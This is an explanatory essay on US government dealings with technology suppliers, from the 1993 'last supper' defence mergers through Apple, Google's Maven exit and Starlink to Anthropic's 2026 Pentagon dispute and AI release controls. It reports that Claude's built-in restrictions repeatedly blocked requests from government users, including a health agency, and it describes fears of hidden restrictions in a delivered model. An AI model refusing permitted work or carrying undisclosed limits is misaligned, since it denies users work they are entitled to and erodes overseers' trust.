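In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of 20 to 25 defence companies to dinner. Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, sat next to Aspin and asked why they were there. In WBUR's radio programme *The last supper* (2023), Augustine recalled Aspin telling him that he would find out in a few minutes and probably wouldn't like it. Perry then showed a chart of how many companies the Pentagon could afford to keep in each of 16 kinds of equipment, and for seven of them it could afford only one. Augustine told a reporter the next day that it had been a last supper, and the dinner became known by that name. He remembers it being in the autumn, but Federal Times' *The End of the Cold War* (2015) dates it to July.

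Officials refused to choose which firms would survive. Perry later said, "We will stand by and watch it happen," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry* (1998). From July 1993, however, the Pentagon helped to pay for plant closures and other restructuring on contracts that changed hands in a merger, a policy that critics called "payoffs for layoffs". GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1997) that the Pentagon estimated about $755 million in costs and at least $3.3 billion in savings for a group of mergers. By late 1998 the Pentagon believed it had realised $2.1 billion of those savings. In *Defense Industry* (1998), GAO agreed that some costs had fallen by hundreds of millions of dollars but said it could find no way to measure the total precisely.

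Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Raytheon bought the defence businesses of Texas Instruments and Hughes. According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the Pentagon, fell during the 1990s from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman.

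The famous figure of 51 companies becoming five is less precise than it looks. In 1998 Air & Space Forces Magazine counted the 51 companies from about 1984, included major subcontractors, and listed the electronics firm Litton among the five instead of General Dynamics. The 51 were the predecessors of five large companies, and they had never all competed for the same work.

The dinner probably gets too much credit, or blame, for the mergers. Mullins (2025), a former Pentagon adviser, argued in *The Myths of the Last Supper* that the industry would have consolidated anyway. A Pentagon official had told executives in 1992 that mergers were inevitable, and Martin Marietta announced its purchase of General Electric's aerospace business that November. Mullins also cited research that found defence mergers followed the merger wave in the wider economy more closely than they followed the defence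 budget. Still, the five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contracts had been roughly flat for nine years and began to climb quickly in 1994, so the Pentagon's encouragement may well have affected the timing.

### Fewer bidders, but not clearly higher prices

O'Keefe found that courts and regulators let the vast majority of the mergers through, but consistently rejected the argument that antitrust law had no useful role in defence. Some people in the industry had held this view because they thought a single buyer could keep prices down by itself. The Pentagon took no formal position on any merger until 1994. That year an advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, recommended that the Pentagon give the antitrust agencies its views and leave the decision to them. The panel found no case in which a court had allowed an otherwise illegal defence merger for the sake of national security.

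There was informal pressure, however. Augustine recalled that when antitrust officials made the General Electric purchase difficult, he told Perry that if the Pentagon really wanted consolidation, it had better get the rest of the government to cooperate. The officials cooperated afterwards.

The Pentagon's 2022 report shows how far the number of American suppliers fell:

| Weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
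|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

These counts need some care. GAO's *Defense Industry* (1998), published earlier that year than the report on savings, listed four missile makers. The table in the Pentagon's report names only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as current suppliers of launch vehicles, but SpaceX was launching military satellites by 2020.

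Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, studied how the mergers affected contracts between 1985 and 2001. They compared product markets, because a merger affected some more than others, depending on how much of each market the two firms already held. By their estimates, a merger of two firms with 10 percent of a market each would raise the share of money awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 7 percentage points, and the share going to cost-plus contracts by 5 points. But they found no significant increase in what the Pentagon paid for major weapons.

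They attributed this to buyer power, since a contractor that exploited its position on one aircraft would have to ask the same customer for the next order. This is plausible, but the result also casts doubt on the large savings that some had promised. If the mergers had made weapons much cheaper to build, programmes run by merged companies should have shown a clear fall in cost relative to the others, and they did not. Total spending did fall in the markets that became more concentrated, though the Pentagon may have bought less there.

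In 1998 the government finally stopped a merger, Lockheed Martin's planned $11.6 billion purchase of Northrop Grumman. The deal would have given one company nearly 28 percent of the Pentagon's budget for procurement and research, and the two were the only makers of airborne early warning radar. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Goes to Court to Block Lockheed Martin's Purchase* (1998), Lockheed made 70 percent of its 1997 sales to the American military and Northrop 80 percent. This time the Pentagon supported the lawsuit, and the companies abandoned the merger in July. Augustine complained that nobody had told the industry about a change of policy.

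The state had overruled both companies, and neither could have responded by leaving the defence business. The decision preserved a competitor but could not bring back those already lost. In 2022 the Pentagon reported that competition rates for major weapons and equipment were usually only 15 to 40 percent by value, and it promised to scrutinise future mergers more closely.

### Apple and the locked iPhone

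In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a gunfight with police. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that one of them, Syed Farook, had used for his job with the county. The county owned the phone and agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and it imposed growing delays between attempts. The FBI could not copy the data and guess on a faster computer, because the encryption key depended partly on a secret number built into the phone's processor.

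On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to help the FBI get into Farook's iPhone. Apple would have had to write a special version of the phone's operating system that disabled the erasure function, let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically and removed the extra delays between guesses. The FBI could not do this alone because an iPhone accepts system software only with Apple's digital signature. The order let Apple restrict the software to Farook's phone and keep it on Apple's premises.

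The phone's hardware would still have needed about 0.08 seconds for each guess:

longest search = number of possible passcodes × 0.08 seconds

A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, so the FBI would have found it in less than 14 minutes. A six-digit passcode would have taken up to 22 hours. Apple estimated that writing the software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers, such as issuing search warrants. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a Bell System company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was and whether the FBI needed its help. Government lawyers argued that Apple met all three tests, because it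 controlled the phone's software, could easily afford the work and was the only company able to do it.

Apple replied that the telephone company had merely used its existing equipment, whereas Apple would have to create something it considered dangerous. It warned that other prosecutors would ask for the same help with other phones. Apple also argued that forcing it to write code would violate its freedom of speech, and that Congress had considered such a duty without imposing it. The last argument resembled Justice Jackson's reasoning in the steel seizure case. On 29 February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, James Orenstein, accepted much of Apple's argument and refused a similar order in a drug investigation.

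No appeals court resolved the disagreement between the two judges. The day before Pym's hearing in March, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it another possible way to open the phone. A week later it announced that it had succeeded, and Pym cancelled her order. The government had also asked a higher judge to overrule Orenstein, but it dropped that request in April after someone supplied the passcode to the phone in his case.

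The FBI's director, James Comey, implied that the method had cost more than $1.3 million, while Senator Dianne Feinstein put the price at $900,000. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI unit working on the phone had not asked all its colleagues for help before the government went to court. A contractor known to another FBI unit was already close to finishing a solution. The government therefore had a much better alternative than its lawyers had told Pym, but poor communication inside the FBI had kept them from knowing about it.

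Apple could not lawfully ignore a final court order, but it could sustain a long fight because it had hundreds of millions of other customers, many of whom cared about privacy. The government ended the fight by finding another supplier, whose method gave it the contents of one phone but did not work on newer models. It gained no right to make Apple write software.

### Google leaves Project Maven

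Military drones record far more video than analysts can watch. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to develop software that would pick out vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. Google joined that September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology services company. Google provided its TensorFlow machine learning software, which was already free to the public, along with cloud computing and engineers to help build the system.

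Google said the software flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Many employees were unconvinced, because the military could use the same analysis to choose targets. After the contract became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. Google had told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed executives hoped for as much as $250 million a year.

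The employees had the kind of bargaining power that Leung attributed to researchers. Rival companies were competing to hire people with their skills, and a damaged reputation among engineers would have hurt Google far more than losing one small contract. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

A week later Pichai published a set of principles for Google's AI work. As quoted by O'Keefe, they ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Under this wording, Google could still have defended Maven by arguing that its main purpose was to analyse video. Pichai also said the company would continue to work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

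Maven continued without Google. ECS remained a main contractor, Microsoft and Amazon supplied some of the technology, and the data analysis company Palantir became the best-known supplier. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and American forces were still using the system in 2026. Google's refusal may have delayed the military, but it did not stop it from getting the technology it wanted.

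O'Keefe worried that a government might threaten a company with antitrust action to make it abandon principles like Google's. Among twelve American cases, O'Keefe found only one, the 1950s case against the banana company United Fruit, in which officials had used antitrust law for an unrelated security purpose. Even that case had begun for ordinary economic reasons. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in 2020, but no public evidence links that case to Maven.

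Google changed course gradually and by its own decision. In December 2022 it joined Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in winning places on a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google was free to withdraw the promise its employees had won, just as it had been free not to renew the service the Pentagon bought in 2017.

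### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. Its owner, SpaceX, was less independent of the American government than Apple or Google, since NASA and the armed forces bought many of its rocket launches. But most of Starlink's customers were private, and no other company could offer Ukraine a comparable network. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, for help. Musk switched on the service within hours. The Ukrainian army soon depended on Starlink terminals, some donated by SpaceX and many more paid for by others, including the American and Polish governments.

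In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. A year later CNN reported, citing Walter Isaacson's forthcoming biography of Musk, that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast during the attack.

Musk denied this, and Isaacson corrected the account within days. Coverage had never extended to Crimea, although the Ukrainians thought it did. When they learned it didn't, they asked Musk to switch it on, and he refused. Isaacson said he had wrongly believed that Musk set the policy of not covering Crimea on the night of the attack. Musk wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He later added that American sanctions on Crimea prevented him from providing service there without the government's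 permission, and that he would have obeyed a request from the president.

The request and the refusal are well established, but the story of a shutdown during the attack was wrong. The evidence for Musk's reasons comes mainly from his own statements. In July 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported a separate incident in which Musk allegedly ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian advance in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

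In September 2022 SpaceX also asked the Pentagon to pay for the service, which it estimated would cost nearly $400 million over the next twelve months. Musk withdrew the request in October after it became public, but American officials now knew that an ally's army depended on a company that had no firm obligation to keep providing the service. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, negotiated with Musk by telephone and later said he had thought it important to treat Musk like a statesman.

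On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, but kept the terms secret. Press reports put the price at about $23 million for a year. According to the *New York Times*, the Pentagon bought 400 to 500 new terminals and the right to decide where in Ukraine they would work. Ukraine already had tens of thousands of other terminals, and SpaceX still controlled where those could connect. The Pentagon therefore controlled only a small part of the network, and only while it kept renewing the contract.

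## AI companies and the United States government, 2025–2026

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. These companies make large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks with little supervision. The military was a small customer for them. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and by February 2026 its sales were running at about $14 billion a year. That month Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over how the military could use its model, Claude. By June 2026 the government was also intervening in when AI companies could release new models to anyone.

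### The two restrictions

The fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a version called Claude Gov, which it accessed through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms let these agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could choose a target and attack it without a human decision. Both restrictions were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it signed the 2025 agreement.

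In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead of restricting particular ones. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It objected to autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Its objection to mass surveillance was partly legal. An agency can lawfully buy many kinds of data about Americans, and AI can combine them far faster than human analysts could. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written with this in mind.

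On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies. Both men had now made the kind of public commitments that Muthoo warned can prevent two negotiators from reaching a deal. The talks stayed polite in private. Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

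Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which bars a company's products from some or all defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

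The government never tried to carry out the second threat, and its legal authority to do so was uncertain. Anthropic already supplied Claude Gov, and the two restrictions existed only in the contract, so an order could perhaps have overridden them without any change to the software. An order to retrain the model would have been much harder to defend legally.

### The announcements of 27 February

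Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it.

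The last order was the most dangerous for Anthropic. The company could easily afford to lose a $200 million agreement because it had so many private customers, but Hegseth's order threatened that business too, since many large companies do some military work. Amazon and Google, which supplied much of Anthropic's computing power, were both military contractors. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the announcements, and the company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Cammell Laird had faced a similar problem in 1907, when its removal from the Admiralty's list also damaged its chances of selling abroad.

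The two designations Hegseth signed on 3 March, each under a different procurement law, were narrower than the announcement. They barred Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but did not stop contractors from using it in their other business. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### OpenAI's contract

On the night of 27 February, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI also opposed domestic mass surveillance and wanted humans to remain responsible for the use of force. The company published part of the contract the next day and announced changes to the contract a few days later, after criticism from the public and its own staff.

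| Subject | Anthropic's terms | The published part of OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most military and intelligence work, with two prohibitions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited, even where the law allows them | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | Compliance with existing surveillance law. The later changes ruled out intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased personal data |
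| Where the model runs | On the Pentagon's or a contractor's systems, out of Anthropic's sight | In the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI's original limits mostly repeated duties the Pentagon already had. The term on weapons, for example, prohibited only uses that the Pentagon's own policy already prohibited. The company said the contract referred to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. OpenAI relied more on running the models itself, so that its staff and software might notice or block misuse. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater".

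The change on surveillance brought OpenAI's terms closer to Anthropic's. It covered purchased data, one of Anthropic's main worries, although the words "intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws" left the Pentagon considerable room. The Pentagon accepted this wording from OpenAI within days, so it probably did not object to every limit on surveillance. It may have objected more to a limit that went beyond the law and that a supplier would interpret.

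### Who should decide

The case for the Pentagon rests on democratic accountability and does not require Anthropic to have bad motives. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defence secretary, and Congress writes the laws that bind them both, but the public does not elect Anthropic's directors. If some lawful kinds of surveillance or autonomous weapons are too dangerous, Congress can forbid them for every agency and supplier after a public debate. Limits in one company's contract are set in private and can change whenever the company changes its mind.

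Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions. Anthropic had presented such exceptions as a concession, but an officer facing an incoming missile could hardly wait for the company's answer. According to Lawfare, the government also feared that undisclosed restrictions in Claude, reflecting the company's private moral views, might endanger soldiers and civilians.

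This last fear has no close parallel among the older cases. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles that it calls a constitution, and Armstrong had no way to build such principles into a gun. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One of those users was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

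Anthropic's supporters answer that declining to sell a product for a particular use is different from commanding the armed forces. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, as Hegseth himself pointed out, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. A maker may also know better than its customer where a product is likely to fail. A lawful use can still be unsafe, and a company that sells a tool for work it considers unsafe may share responsibility for the result. The restrictions were also not a surprise, since the Pentagon had worked under them for about two years.

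The critics' stronger objection is to the punishment. Ordinary rules for suspending or debarring a contractor give it notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth instead used laws that Congress had written mainly to guard against spies and saboteurs. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the government could now treat openly stated licence terms as a security threat. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic, although their companies stood to gain from its exclusion.

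The Pentagon's argument about democracy is a good reason for it not to buy Claude, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The argument is a much weaker reason for telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, because their private use of Claude gave Anthropic no say over any military operation.

### A risk and a necessity

On 24 February Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic either a danger to the military's supply chain or so essential that the government could compel it to supply the military. Critics said the two could not both be true. Hegseth's announcement three days later had the same problem, because he called Anthropic a risk to national security while requiring it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

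But a product can be both valuable and risky. The Admiralty worried about depending on Pollen because its ships might come to need his equipment. A military that relies on Claude would be in trouble if Anthropic withdrew it, and phasing it out gradually is less disruptive than removing it immediately.

This defence explains the phase-out better than it explains the ultimatum. Hegseth presented the two measures as alternative penalties for the same refusal, so neither seems to have followed from an assessment of the product. At the meeting he did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. On 2 March, Michael described Anthropic in a memorandum as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

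Other parts of the government also kept working with Anthropic. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave selected organisations access to it for defensive work. The press reported that month that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, had begun using it. Senior White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. Lin thought these contacts were inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own software.

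### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March. By law, challenges to one designation go directly to the D.C. Circuit, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic challenged the other designation and the orders of 27 February in Lin's court in California.

Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. Michael called her decision "a disgrace". On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The United States was then at war with Iran. In its order, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively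 contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a conflict.

The courts reached opposite final decisions a month apart:

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a law on defence purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
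| Who could pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Lawful because of the urgency, and harmless |
| Result | The designation and the orders of 27 February were unlawful | The Pentagon could exclude Claude, by two votes to one |

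The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. It is hard to call an American company with no hostile ties an adversary, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

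Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" took its meaning from nearby words such as "sabotage", and so covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. Otherwise, she warned, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key points, while Congress's statements about the law suggested a narrower purpose.

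The judges also differed over what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. Lin found no evidence against the company's account that a delivered model does not change, and that Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. Katsas replied that the military could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, which Anthropic would train. Those versions could give Anthropic a way to add restrictions even without a remote switch. But the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before anyone uses it in operations, and the government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss a hidden restriction. Tests may well miss something in a system that nobody fully understands, but the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude itself was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

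Both courts relied on timing when they considered free speech. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the Pentagon had not treated the two restrictions as a security risk in the two years they had been in place, and that the penalties came the day after Amodei criticised the Pentagon in public. Timing cannot show whether the Pentagon was responding to the refusal or the criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and the public criticism.

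Other evidence favours Lin's view that criticism played a part. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk posed by Anthropic had grown partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and he was still negotiating two days later. But the Pentagon might have excluded Claude even if Anthropic had refused quietly, since Hegseth's January memorandum left little room for exceptions. A quiet refusal seems less likely to have led to a government-wide ban announced on social media.

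On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Neither side had announced a settlement by then.

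At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon could still use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling against the broader measures also stood, so contractors could use Claude for their private business and other federal agencies could buy it.

### What a supplier can see

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. American forces used Maven, the targeting system that Google had left in 2018 and that Palantir now supplied. It reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei had said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had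 played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision.

Amodei's answer is consistent with the evidence in Lin's court. Claude Gov gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores or directly observe how the military used the model. Anthropic's two restrictions were promises by the customer, and the company had no reliable way to find out if the customer broke them. By contrast, SpaceX ran the Starlink network in Ukraine and could decide where terminals would connect.

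Anthropic's inability to see how the military uses Claude also weakens the Pentagon's claim that the company might interfere during an operation, though a company can still learn something from its partners or the news. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and media reports said that Anthropic later raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role. Michael wrote that this made the Pentagon doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

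### Control over release

The supply chain designations restricted what the Pentagon and its contractors could use, but in June 2026 the government also began to influence what AI companies could offer everyone else. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It also set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about software flaws.

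The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute, and the order cited none that would allow it. As in the steel seizure case, a president who wanted compulsory powers over private industry would need to find them in existing law or ask Congress for them.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using the new technology, a step the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, including Americans, until 1 July, probably because it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones at short notice.

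The legal basis was doubtful. Export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But an AI model produces its answers on request, and the Harvard Law Review pointed out that the Commerce Department's export office had said potential access was not a release. Officials could have tried to add the models themselves to the list of controlled goods. A Biden administration rule would have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

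Rozenshtein, a law professor who had filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case, called the Commerce Department's letter "standardless" and said it rested on disputed technical facts and personality conflicts. He also noted that Amodei had just argued for a government power to block dangerous models. Amodei wanted outside experts to assess the danger and rules to prevent political favouritism. There is a considerable case for some power of this kind, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws may harm people who never chose to use it. But this does not justify using the power without published standards or a practical way to appeal.

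OpenAI was more accommodating. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of organisations vetted by the government, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. Two weeks earlier, the government had acted against a company that released a model before going through such a process.

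Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, which is short compared with a lawsuit but long in a business where rivals release new models every few months. Even a company likely to win in court may therefore prefer to negotiate, so a legally weak order can still be effective. Delay harms the companies more than the government, which also helps explain why "voluntary" testing has attracted so much suspicion.

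Writers who usually disagree about regulation described the result in similar terms. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours small government, called it "a licensing system in disguise" and thought it worse than formal licensing because companies could hardly challenge it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, reached much the same conclusion. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of decisions about individual companies, made without clear rules by an administration that had promised to leave the industry alone.

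The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to The Information, officials were still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Outsiders therefore could not check how officials chose models to review, what would make them object to a release, or whether they treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike.

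## How writers on AI have used these precedents, 2019–2026

Seven years before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Leung predicted, by comparing AI with earlier technologies, that AI companies would come under growing pressure to serve national defence. Other writers have since used history to forecast, or to argue about, how far the American government will take control of the industry.

### Leung's three phases

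Leung's thesis is about "strategic general purpose technologies", which have uses across the whole economy, can earn their makers a great deal of money and affect national security. She argued that their politics follows a pattern in which researchers first make the basic discoveries, mostly with public money. Companies then see a chance to profit, take over the funding and sell the results around the world. Eventually a few large companies dominate, and an accident, an attack or a foreign rival prompts the government to reassert itself. Researchers have the most influence at the start and lose it as the work shifts from discoveries to products.

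She compared this pattern with the American histories of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography:

| What Leung expected to grow over time | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state relies on companies' commercial technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The state stops companies from spreading technology abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies replace the state as the main support for research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
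| The state restricts what researchers publish and where they work | No | Yes | Yes |
| The public objects when companies sell to the state | No | No | Yes |
| Researchers clash with companies over ethics | No | Yes | No |

Four of the five failures concern objections from the public or from researchers. Leung attributed these failures to differences between companies. Aerospace firms depended on government contracts, so people expected them to serve the state, and the public knew little about most biodefence firms. She also found that the state kept more power over an industry when the state was an essential customer, which fits the defence mergers of the 1990s.

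The comparison is a weaker test of the model than it appears, because Leung used the same cases to refine it. She chose them from seven candidates and left out nuclear technology because its uses were too narrow. She also rated the security relevance of microprocessors as low, which is hard to reconcile with Intel's refusal to join the Pentagon's chip programme in 1979 or with Sematech. The chip industry would have been a useful case because the military went from buying nearly all of its output to buying very little.

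### What has come true

Leung's safest prediction was that the government would use export controls on AI, since the Commerce Department had already asked for comments on the idea in November 2018. Controls on advanced chips followed in 2022, and in June 2026 the government used export rules against Anthropic's newest models. Leung had warned that such controls would work poorly on software, as they had on encryption. The 2026 order was clumsy, because Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from Americans as well.

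The pressure to serve defence has also grown. Leung thought that famous companies might refuse military work on principle while less visible contractors accepted it. But by 2025 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had all signed agreements with the Pentagon, and the argument was over the terms. She also expected new legislation to constrain the companies, but the main measures of 2026 came from the executive branch, acting under older laws.

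Her prediction about researchers is the hardest to judge. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven seemed to contradict it, but she pointed out that Amazon and Microsoft had kept their government contracts in 2018 despite protests from their staff. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons, which supports her prediction. But in 2026 OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract within days of criticism from employees and the public. Staff seem to have kept some influence over the terms of military work while losing the argument about whether to do it.

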